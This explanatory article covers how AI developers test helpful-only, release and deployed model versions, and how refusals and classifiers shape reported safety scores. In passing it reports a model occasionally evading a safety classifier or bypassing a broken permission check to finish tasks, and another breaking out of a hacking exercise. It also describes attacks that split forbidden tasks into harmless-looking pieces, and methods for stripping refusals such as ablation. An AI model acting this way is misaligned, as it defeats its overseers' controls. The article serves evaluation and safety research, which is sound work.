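# Helpful-only AI models, classifiers and abuse monitoring: testing without safeguards and what the results show

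## Helpful-only models, public releases and the safeguards between them

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model made to comply with all requests, without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Developers build such versions mostly to test a model before release. If a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell how much virology the model has learned. A helpful-only version gives an answer that the tester can grade. The public gets a model trained to refuse, along with classifiers (separate AI systems that judge during a conversation whether to block a request or an answer) and abuse monitoring (the review of stored usage for signs of misuse). A test on a helpful-only model therefore leaves out several safeguards that could prevent a real user from getting the same answer.

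### How a chat model learns to help and to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model gets most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law and programming from this stage. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, the collection consisted of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.) A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant because it continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer.

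The next step is to train the model to be helpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a second network that scores responses. If two responses differ in score by Δ, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so a gap of 1 means about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses.

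Harmlessness training used the same method on different data. Workers tried to provoke the model into helping with, say, a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two responses, which the preference model then learned to score lower. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 adversarial ones. Calling this a third stage is partly a convenience, since Bai and colleagues mixed both kinds of data when training their helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic now describes everything after pretraining as post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in its constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave.

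A helpful-only model gets the pretraining and the helpfulness training but not the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. A preference model that has learned only helpfulness will therefore tend to score a harmful answer above a refusal, and an assistant trained with it moves towards compliance. Their purely helpful assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. A raw pretrained model also lacks refusal training, but it follows instructions badly, so testing one could easily understate what the finished assistant can do.

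### Where the term comes from

The vocabulary goes back to Anthropic's early research on models of up to 52 billion parameters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI as "helpful, honest, and harmless". Being harmless included politely refusing dangerous requests, such as help with building a bomb. Being helpful meant attempting a task as long as it does no harm. By that definition, a model that explains bomb-making is not helpful, so a helpful-only model in today's sense is a contradiction. The present meaning became possible in April 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately and could train on one without the other.

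*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) used the phrase "helpful-only AI assistant" for the model at the start of its procedure. The researchers gave this model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, had it criticise and rewrite those answers against a short list of written principles, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites to make it harmless. In 2026, Anthropic instead tests dangerous abilities on a helpful-only version of a model and runs a helpful-only model as an automated attacker against its own safeguards.

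In an older study, Askell and colleagues got a pretrained model to act as an assistant by showing it 14 invented conversations. None contained a refusal, yet the model still often avoided harmful behaviour, which suggests that some reluctance comes with the assistant character before anyone trains for it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work can serve both good and harmful ends). The cause may be different there, but a developer's aim of making a model comply with all requests doesn't guarantee that it will.

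### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital looks after infusion pumps whose maker has gone out of business. She has the pumps' compiled program but not its source code, and she asks Fable 5.1 to find exploitable flaws in it. Someone planning to extort the hospital could send the same request. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks them from doing so in compiled programs because, it says, attackers use that technique more often than defenders do. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for using it.

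The model receives the engineer's message after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the product. The system prompt was written before she arrived, so it contains nothing about her, but it does carry information about the setting, such as whether this is a consumer chat service or a hospital's internal tool. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt, with its production classifiers off. On the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, and with no system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The share of harmful requests that got some help thus fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from zero to 0.34%.

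The input check comes next. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The probe is a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activations, which are not visible in the transcript, instead of its text. A larger classifier then checks the flagged traffic, and the two verdicts together determine whether it is blocked. Because the classifier is a separate system with its own training, a false story that works on the main model does not automatically get past it. The engineer's request falls in a category that Anthropic intends to block, even when the user has good reasons. Anthropic would not count this block as a false positive, because it defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. The false positive rate can therefore be low even if a fair number of honest users are blocked.

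If the classifiers let the message through, the model's own training determines how it responds. The model is the only layer that can give a response between full help and refusal. For example, it can ask which device this is, or decline to write an exploit but explain how to cut the pumps off from the network. It uses the whole conversation, including the engineer's account of her job, but it cannot check that account. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which shares Fable's weights, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models.

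An output check examines what the model has actually written. This matters because a mild question can draw a dangerous answer, and a refusal can include too much detail. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then explained specifically how to inject more safely, the sort of procedural detail that Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flags as harmful. In the engineer's case, the same prompt could produce a list of suspicious functions or a working attack on the pump, and only checking the answer would show which. Anthropic describes a single system that evaluates the conversation, so the input and output checks may be the same software run at two different points.

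What happens to a flagged request depends on the product. Some systems block it. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 uses a fallback, passing the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers subject to its own training and safeguards. Anthropic introduced this arrangement with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions.

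The safeguards described so far work only on the current conversation, while stored records allow review across many. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. One reason it gives is that some attacks are spread across many requests. Testers at Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, carried out such attacks by splitting forbidden tasks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, without ever showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit, each time with help from a second, weaker model. Automated or human reviewers can later compare the pieces that went through the developer's own service, but they would have no record of work done by a second model run elsewhere.

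The last layer is the account, which ties requests to a customer, a payment method and a history, none of which appears in the text of a conversation. A developer can warn an account holder, restrict the account or close it. It can also grant vetted access, which gives checked people or organisations a deployed system with fewer safeguards. Vetted access is the real remedy for the hospital engineer. In September 2026, Anthropic was directing people whose security work would not run on Fable to Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program, and Mythos 5.1 was due to join the program soon.

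### Fable, Mythos and the helpful-only snapshot

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but different safeguards. The helpful-only version that Anthropic used in some of its biology tests was a separate snapshot, a copy saved earlier in training.

| Layer | Helpful-only snapshot | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and helpfulness training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
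| Harmlessness training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's safety instructions in the system prompt | No | No, when tested on the API | Yes, on claude.ai |
| Cyber and biology classifiers | No | Relaxed in the field for which the user has approval | Yes, on most interfaces with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| 30-day record and later review | Not a public product | Yes | Yes |
| Who can use it | Anthropic and its testers | Vetted people and organisations | Anyone |

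Mythos 5.1 refuses most harmful requests, so it is not a helpful-only model, although one passage of the *System Card* describes it as having "no safeguards". The summary of the same document more accurately describes "more permissive safeguards". When Anthropic tested the weights Mythos shares, with no system prompt and no production classifiers, 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. Anthropic's biologists also used a separate helpful-only snapshot because refusals could lower the scores on several of their tests. They could have skipped that version if Mythos had no safeguards at all. The phrase "no safeguards" makes sense if it refers only to the safeguards added around the model.

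Anthropic kept this arrangement after the 5.1 models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the two as one underlying model and says organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the Mythos version. Commenting on their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also says the safeguards are the only difference. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI does something similar with its cyber-capable models, reserving unrestricted access for vetted researchers and for government and corporate partners.

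### Ability, propensity and obtainable help

Results from these versions answer three questions, and much confusion about safety testing comes from using the answer to one of them for another.

To measure what a model can do, testers want refusals and blocks out of the way. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5.1 had to turn a set of known crashes in Firefox 147 into working attacks, in a test environment without the browser's process sandbox. With safeguards off, the release model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, so harmlessness training evidently did little to hold it back. The release model was adequate for this test but not for the biology tests, where several scores come from the helpful-only snapshot.

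Propensity, the testers' term for what a model tends to do, has to be tested on the release model, with its harmlessness training in place. A helpful-only model is no guide to it, because the developer has deliberately changed that tendency. Tests of the two models are useful together, however. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, which didn't show how skilled it was. The helpful-only version complied and performed well below what an autonomous operation needs. On the corresponding test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and its targets were simulated people. Propensity also covers more than refusal. When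 Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it occasionally found the model evading a safety classifier or bypassing a broken permission check to finish a user's task.

Anthropic says the deployed Fable 5.1 gives users about as much help with cybersecurity as Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently across all of the company's tests of cyber ability, so the fallback model did the work, and Anthropic saw no point in reporting separate cyber scores for Fable. An ordinary user who asks directly therefore gets roughly an older model's help, even though the underlying weights produced 245 exploits in 250 attempts. A user would get more help by using a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard, or by having an application for Mythos approved.

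The help users can get from a model can also change overnight without any change to its weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on the two-month-old Fable 5 by about 85%. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. A June measurement of what biologists could get from the public product would have been out of date by September, though a June score of the model's ability would still have been valid.

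The developer of a downloadable model cannot run the outer layers of safeguards. Whoever downloads the weights writes the system prompt and decides whether to install any classifier, and the developer has no record of use and no account to close. Harmlessness training remains in the downloaded weights, but the new owner can weaken or remove it with further training. A determined user can therefore get close to the model's full capabilities, which makes a helpful-only test a far more direct guide to real use than it is for Fable 5.1.

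## Choosing which version to test and stating which was tested

A safety test score applies only to the version of the model tested, so before testing, a tester has to choose a version based on whose access the test should imitate. Someone who steals the weights can run them without the classifiers, while a customer on the developer's website has to get past every safeguard at once.

| Question | Version to test | Error from using another version |
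|---|---|---|
| What could a thief, an insider or a fully successful jailbreaker obtain? | Helpful-only model, with the release model as a check | On the release model alone, refusals look like inability |
| How well did harmlessness training work? | Release model, classifiers off | On the deployed system, the other layers hide weak training |
| What does an ordinary user get? | Deployed system, with its usual system prompt and fallback | Unguarded versions overstate the harmful help and miss the harmless requests that safeguards block |
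| What can a determined hostile user get? | Deployed system, under sustained attack | Direct requests alone make the safeguards look stronger than they are |
| What does a vetted customer get? | The configuration that customer receives | Results from the public product understate it |

### The helpful-only model and the worst case

A helpful-only model is the closest a tester can come to what people could obtain by getting around the safeguards. A thief can train the refusals out of stolen weights, an insider may be able to use an unguarded copy directly, and a jailbreak that works completely gives an attacker any information the model can provide. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) add fine-tuning services, which some developers offer so that customers can train a model on their own data. Researchers have repeatedly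 got harmful training data past the moderation on these services.

Testing a helpful-only version still gives only an estimate of what a model can do. Testers may miss prompts or tools that would bring out more, and making a model compliant can damage its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for several of the hardest biology tests, one from Astra itself and one from a helpful-only version. On predicting how single mutations change the function of SHP2, a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry different mammals' receptors, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. All four scores were below OpenAI's warning levels of 0.60 for the protein test and 0.75 for the virus test. It makes sense to test both versions and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did in its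 table for the protein test, because someone who stole the model could use whichever version worked better.

Testers can use the release model instead of a helpful-only one when the model rarely refuses the test's tasks. Anthropic ran two tests of biological design on the final Mythos 5.1. In one, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences from unexplained measurements, and in the other, predict which variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly. Both look like ordinary data analysis. For expert red teaming, specialists tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and they generally used the helpful-only snapshot.

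### How refusals distort a score

OpenAI ran four easier biology tests, which measure help to novices, on the release model and published two scores for each. The first scores the model's responses as given, and the second counts every refusal as a correct answer. The thresholds come from the performance of human experts.

| Test | As answered | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
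| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On three of these tests, the refusals don't affect the result because both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, but they do affect it on the test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). That test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 wrong ones. A tester who counted the refusals as wrong answers would report that Astra falls well short of the experts, even though the 16 refusals and evasive answers don't show whether it knew the answers.

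Evaluators can correct for refusals in more than one way. Let c be the share of questions the model answers correctly, w the share it answers wrongly and r the share it refuses. Counting refusals as correct gives c + r, which is 90% for the tacit-knowledge test and is the most the model could have scored in that run if it had answered every question. Leaving refusals out gives c/(c + w), or about 86%, which is a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. That is doubtful, because a model tends to refuse the questions that look most dangerous.

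Counting refusals as correct also makes models appear to become more capable as they learn to refuse more. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in the reported scores to safety training.

Published scores are hard to compare because evaluators correct for refusals in different ways. Astra has three scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Two are the 55.78% and 63.11% in the table. The third, 57.8%, comes from SecureBio's own run on a pre-release copy of Astra, with refusals left out. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.58 on an updated version of the same test, and it took several scores in that group of tests from the helpful-only snapshot. The near-tie between 57.8% and 0.58 is therefore weak evidence about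 which model knows more virology. Differences of a few points can also come from the test software. Among Anthropic's older models, Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the company's old implementation of the test but trails it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one.

Testing a helpful-only model on the same questions would give a measured result instead of a corrected one, except on the few questions that even a helpful-only model refuses. This is a good reason to run the test whenever refusals could move a result across a threshold.

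### The release model and the deployed system

To judge harmlessness training, a tester runs the trained model with the other safeguards switched off. This is useful because a classifier can miss a request, and then only the model's training can stop it from answering. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the other safeguards, on difficult conversations drawn from real use, to check that the model's own behaviour was acceptable. It ran its jailbreak tests the same way and notes that they measure only one layer of protection.

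Testing only the finished product can hide a decline in the model itself. In Anthropic's test of harmful requests with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, the lowest share among the five models compared. Opus 5 scored 96.34% and Mythos 5 scored 97.09%. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%, above Opus 5's 98.54% and within a hundredth of a point of the best score. The system prompt made up for a model that had become slightly worse at refusing harmful requests, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. Anyone who saw only the claude.ai results would miss this and conclude that Fable 5.1 refused such requests more reliably than Opus 5.

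The classifiers were still off in the website tests, so those figures don't describe the deployed system either. They show what the system prompt adds to the model. A claude.ai user could presumably get even less harmful help.

A tester who wants to know what an ordinary user gets has to leave everything on, including instructions that seem too mundane to count as a safeguard. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data. Normally these agents have a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. Without the policy, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's advantage was more than fivefold without the policy, which reflects progress in training, but less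 than threefold with it, which is the difference a customer would notice. OpenAI calls the condition without the policy "Base Model", an unfortunate label because the term usually means a model that has only been through pretraining.

Results from tests without safeguards can just as easily be quoted as if they described the product. After its models broke out of a hacking exercise, OpenAI planted decoy targets beside exercises of the same kind, and GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time. OpenAI had deliberately selected the hardest exercises and switched off its cyber safeguards, and it warns that the result does not describe normal use.

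A hostile user has the same deployed system as everyone else but keeps trying after a refusal, so the test needs an attacker with time, tools and some knowledge of what gets blocked. In Anthropic's automated version, a helpful-only model acts as the attacker. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times, see which requests the safeguards block, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. The attack counts as a success only if an automatic check confirms that it worked, for example that the files in a victim's directory are encrypted.

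Anthropic says it ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off partly because vetted customers can use the model that way. The results therefore show the capabilities available to approved security users, as well as what the underlying model can do.

### The case for reporting both sides

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish test results for the same model before and after safeguards are added. They classify models by how dangerous their abilities are before safeguards and how reliably they refuse harmful requests afterwards. A model with little dangerous ability that refuses reliably might be safe to release even as a download. If it refuses poorly, it may still be safe to release, but the result shows the developer that its safeguards aren't ready for a stronger successor. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe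 as a restricted service, provided the developer keeps the weights secret and secures them against theft. If a dangerous model refuses poorly, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve.

A tester who makes only one of these measurements can't distinguish two of these cases. Reliable refusals alone don't show whether a theft of the weights would matter, and a tester who finds dangerous ability still needs to know how reliably the model refuses before judging whether a public service would be acceptable.

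The paper includes a demonstration on four models from 2024. The researchers had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated chemical knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions that were mild enough for the released models to answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and the other three complied with 10–15%. If the limit for chemical knowledge is a score of 60%, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, and o1 needed mainly protection against theft and jailbreaks. If the limit is 80%, all four models were acceptable.

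This works as an illustration, which is all the authors claim. With 39 requests, each answer changes the compliance rate by about 2.6 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-4o and the other three models is solid, but the order of those three means little. The multiple-choice method is useful to outsiders who can't get a helpful-only model, but it sets only a lower limit, because choosing the right answer from a list is easier than guiding someone through a procedure and less useful to an attacker.

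Bowen and colleagues' division into "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" is also too coarse for current products. They count a model as post-mitigation if it has had refusal training or has filters around it. Both of Anthropic's figures for harmful requests, with and without a system prompt, would therefore count as post-mitigation, as would a test of Fable 5.1 with every classifier running. Distinguishing the release model from the deployed system avoids this problem.

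### What companies disclosed then and now

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports and found few that covered testing both with and without safeguards. Google's dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 1.5 used only the model with safeguards, and its model card mentioned more frequent refusals without giving a rate. Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without specifying how often it still refused, and published no matching results with safeguards on. OpenAI's report on o1 was the best of the group, with detailed comparisons of versions before and after safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its V3 model, and Alibaba reported only a cursory one for Qwen-2. Most outside evaluators had tested only versions with safeguards, perhaps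 because they had no access to others.

These findings concern models from 2024 and no longer describe Anthropic. The Fable 5.1 card reports results from a helpful-only snapshot, the release model with classifiers off, and the product with classifiers on, but it rarely reports the same test with and without safeguards. Anthropic published detailed cyber ability scores without safeguards but none for Fable 5.1, so readers have to find a number in the card for Opus 4.8, the fallback model. OpenAI now publishes paired scores for several biology tests, which isolate the effect of refusal training but not that of the classifiers.

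One reasonable objection to publishing more is that detailed results can help attackers, who could try the requests that got past the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues accept this, and suggest that companies publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold and give the full methods and results to government institutes in confidence. OpenAI already does something similar. It published a summary of an internal report on Astra's safeguards but withheld details that attackers could use, and it shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outsiders.

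This kind of secrecy should cover prompts, transcripts and how a successful attack works, but it rarely has to cover which version was tested. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a virology score came from a helpful-only snapshot. A statement that a particular product runs without a particular classifier would be an exception, because it could point attackers to the easiest target. A company might reasonably give that detail only to a regulator.

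Unguarded results could also alarm people who don't know what they mean. A headline about Mythos 5.1's 245 working Firefox exploits would be accurate but would leave out that the browser was missing defences and that the public product has blocks. Governments and security teams need the figure to prepare for the model being stolen or for a competitor's model with fewer safeguards. It is therefore better to print the figure beside the guarded result, as Bowen and colleagues want, than to withhold it.

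Bowen and colleagues argue for testing models both with and without safeguards, because tests should guide planning for stronger models as well as support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to operate. Some people think one kind of test is enough, since a developer can make a safety case by showing either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses. The newest models provide a simpler reason to do both. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI rates Astra at "Critical", the top level of its scale, for cybersecurity. In these fields the companies can't argue that the model is incapable, so their case depends on the safeguards, and testing without them shows how much harm they have to prevent.

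The paper also concedes that a helpful-only model built just for testing is another dangerous model to protect, but says that strict security and restricted access can manage this risk.

### What outside evaluators receive

The arrangements vary widely between evaluators, even for one model. OpenAI gave SecureBio four configurations of Astra: a pre-release copy, a helpful-only copy and two with safeguards. SecureBio could therefore measure ability and refusal separately. Apollo Research, which tests for deception, had a near-final copy for three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of those days. It had never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's rate of recognising tests with that of the older GPT-5.5.

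The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated attacks. It also ran out of time for its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking ability and reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one set. OpenAI did not state in its summary of the results which safeguards were on, so readers cannot tell from it whether refusals or blocks account for any of the other 140.

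Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. METR, a nonprofit that assesses how far AI could automate AI research, had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR says it did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. More time might have added a good deal to the assessment, but a helpful-only version would probably have added little, since models seldom refuse to speed up a training run.

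The version tested is only one thing to check when judging an outside evaluation. Testing time also matters, because an evaluator with three days to test the right version may miss more than one with three months to test a model with safeguards.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most specific rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, which include large-scale dangers to public health, safety or security. The code is voluntary, but in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, its chairs describe the safety chapter as one way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

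The code's glossary defines which versions count as the "model". When a developer assesses risk, the term covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A developer that tested only its product with safeguards would not have assessed the model in this sense. For comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version, so a developer can't combine the best features of several. The glossary also lists repeating a test with stronger or weaker safeguards as one way to show that the result is sound.

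The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rules on outside testing in the code's appendix. Developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, its reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The exemption for developers who can't find evaluators could prove generous.

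According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires developers to bring out at least as much of a model's ability as likely misusers could, using methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computing time. Testing a release model that refuses half the questions would hardly meet that standard if likely misusers could train the refusals away.

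Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The summary they publish needs only high-level descriptions, and they may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

American state law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not require them to give evaluators a version without safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

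In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that comes closer to what a reader of a system card needs. Developers who follow it identify the versions they tested, explain how these relate to the released model, and describe which safeguards were active during the test. Reviewers can already use it as a checklist.

### What a report must state

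A report can identify the tested version in a few lines. For each result it should give:

- the snapshot, and how it differs from the released model;
- any training the developer removed or reversed, and how often the model still refused;
- which safeguards were on and which were off, layer by layer;
- the interface, such as the API, a website or a coding tool;
- the system prompt, or the fact that there was none;
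- whether flagged requests went to a fallback model, and whose answers the tester scored;
- whether refusals counted as wrong, counted as right or dropped out of the score.

A short label may not make clear which version was tested. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards", then says in the next paragraph that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The descriptions are nearly identical, but the models are very different because only the helpful-only version lacks harmlessness training. Similarly, in 2024 Meta described cyber tests of Llama 3 as "without guardrails", although Bowen and colleagues point out that the model kept refusing.

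The product names alone don't identify which version was tested either. In the card's cyber section, "Fable 5.1" means the model with its classifiers active. In the section on harmful requests, Anthropic ran every test without the classifiers, and where it distinguishes the two names, "Mythos 5.1" means the API with no system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai with one.

The biology results are the least clear about which version was tested. Anthropic states at the start of its risk chapter that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later it says that it used several snapshots and that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only one, but it does not identify those scores. On one long virology task the model scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Refusals may have lowered that score if it came from the release model,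 in which case the model's true ability could be higher, but they had little effect if it came from the helpful-only snapshot.

Anthropic's description of the cyber tests is nearly complete. It states that they were run on Mythos 5.1 through the API with safeguards off, and elsewhere in the card it states that any test without a label used the final snapshot by default. Adding "harmlessness training intact" and the system prompt would complete the description and prevent readers from mistaking the result for that of a helpful-only model.

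## Making a helpful-only model and checking that it shows full ability

A developer can make a helpful-only model by keeping a snapshot from before harmlessness training, by training a finished model to comply, or by editing out the internal signal that makes it refuse. Any of these methods can leave some refusals behind, weaken the model or unintentionally change its behaviour in other ways. Unless a tester checks for these faults, readers may mistake a low score caused by a badly made test version for the limit of the model's ability.

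### How developers remove refusals

Keeping a snapshot is the least invasive method, because the developer only has to save a copy of the model before training it on harmlessness data. But the copy lacks anything the model learns later, and a developer who mixes helpfulness and harmlessness data, as Bai and colleagues did, never has a model trained only on helpfulness to save. Refusals can also appear without any harmlessness training. In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two schemes that train AI safety researchers, taught open pretrained models to follow instructions using only harmless maths conversations. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests. They may have learned this from the many AI conversations now on the web.

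Training towards compliance starts from the finished model. The developer trains it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, or uses reinforcement learning to reward compliance. This method keeps what the model learned late in training and can remove nearly all refusals, but it can make the answers worse and change the model's character.

Refusal ablation, or "abliteration", needs no training. Researchers compare the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and treat the difference as the signal for refusal. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that signal. The edit takes little compute and does little measurable damage, but it may not remove every refusal. In a week of informal comparisons, one researcher found that ablated models kept their original tendencies and sometimes still refused, and that full compliance usually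 required fine-tuning.

| Method | Ability | Completeness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Lacks anything learned later | Some refusals can come from pretraining | Few from the method itself |
| Training towards compliance | Factual knowledge survives, but written answers can get worse | Refusals can fall almost to zero | Misaligned behaviour, regret, flattery |
| Refusal ablation | Little measured loss | Some refusals can remain | Any slant the model learned on a topic stays |

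Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic describes the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June 2026, as earlier than the final model. Elsewhere, it says the harmlessness safeguards in its helpful-only variants were "trained away". Together, these descriptions suggest an early snapshot with some compliance training added, which could have the drawbacks of both methods.

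### What happens to ability: two studies from 2025

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning and ablation on the same downloadable models. The models came from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers wanted to know how much dangerous help a model would give with and without its refusals. They measured knowledge and compliance separately and multiplied the two, because they knew of no test that made realistic requests for help with weapons and graded the responses against experts' answers, and publishing one would be dangerous. For knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For compliance, they had a language model write 1,111 openly harmful questions and another model judge whether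 each response complied. The "safety gap" is the difference in this product between the model with its refusals and the model without them.

Refusals could still have distorted the multiple-choice scores, so the researchers used the model's probabilities instead of its written answers. They compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D as its first word and took the highest as its answer. This works even when the model would have refused, but only on multiple-choice questions and only with access to the probabilities.

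Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals did not change it significantly. Removing refusals did raise compliance with dangerous biology requests, from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% increases accuracy multiplied by compliance from about 0.04 to 0.81, compared with only 0.52 after the same rise for a model with 55% accuracy. The gap between the original models and those without refusals therefore widened with model size, since larger models had more knowledge.

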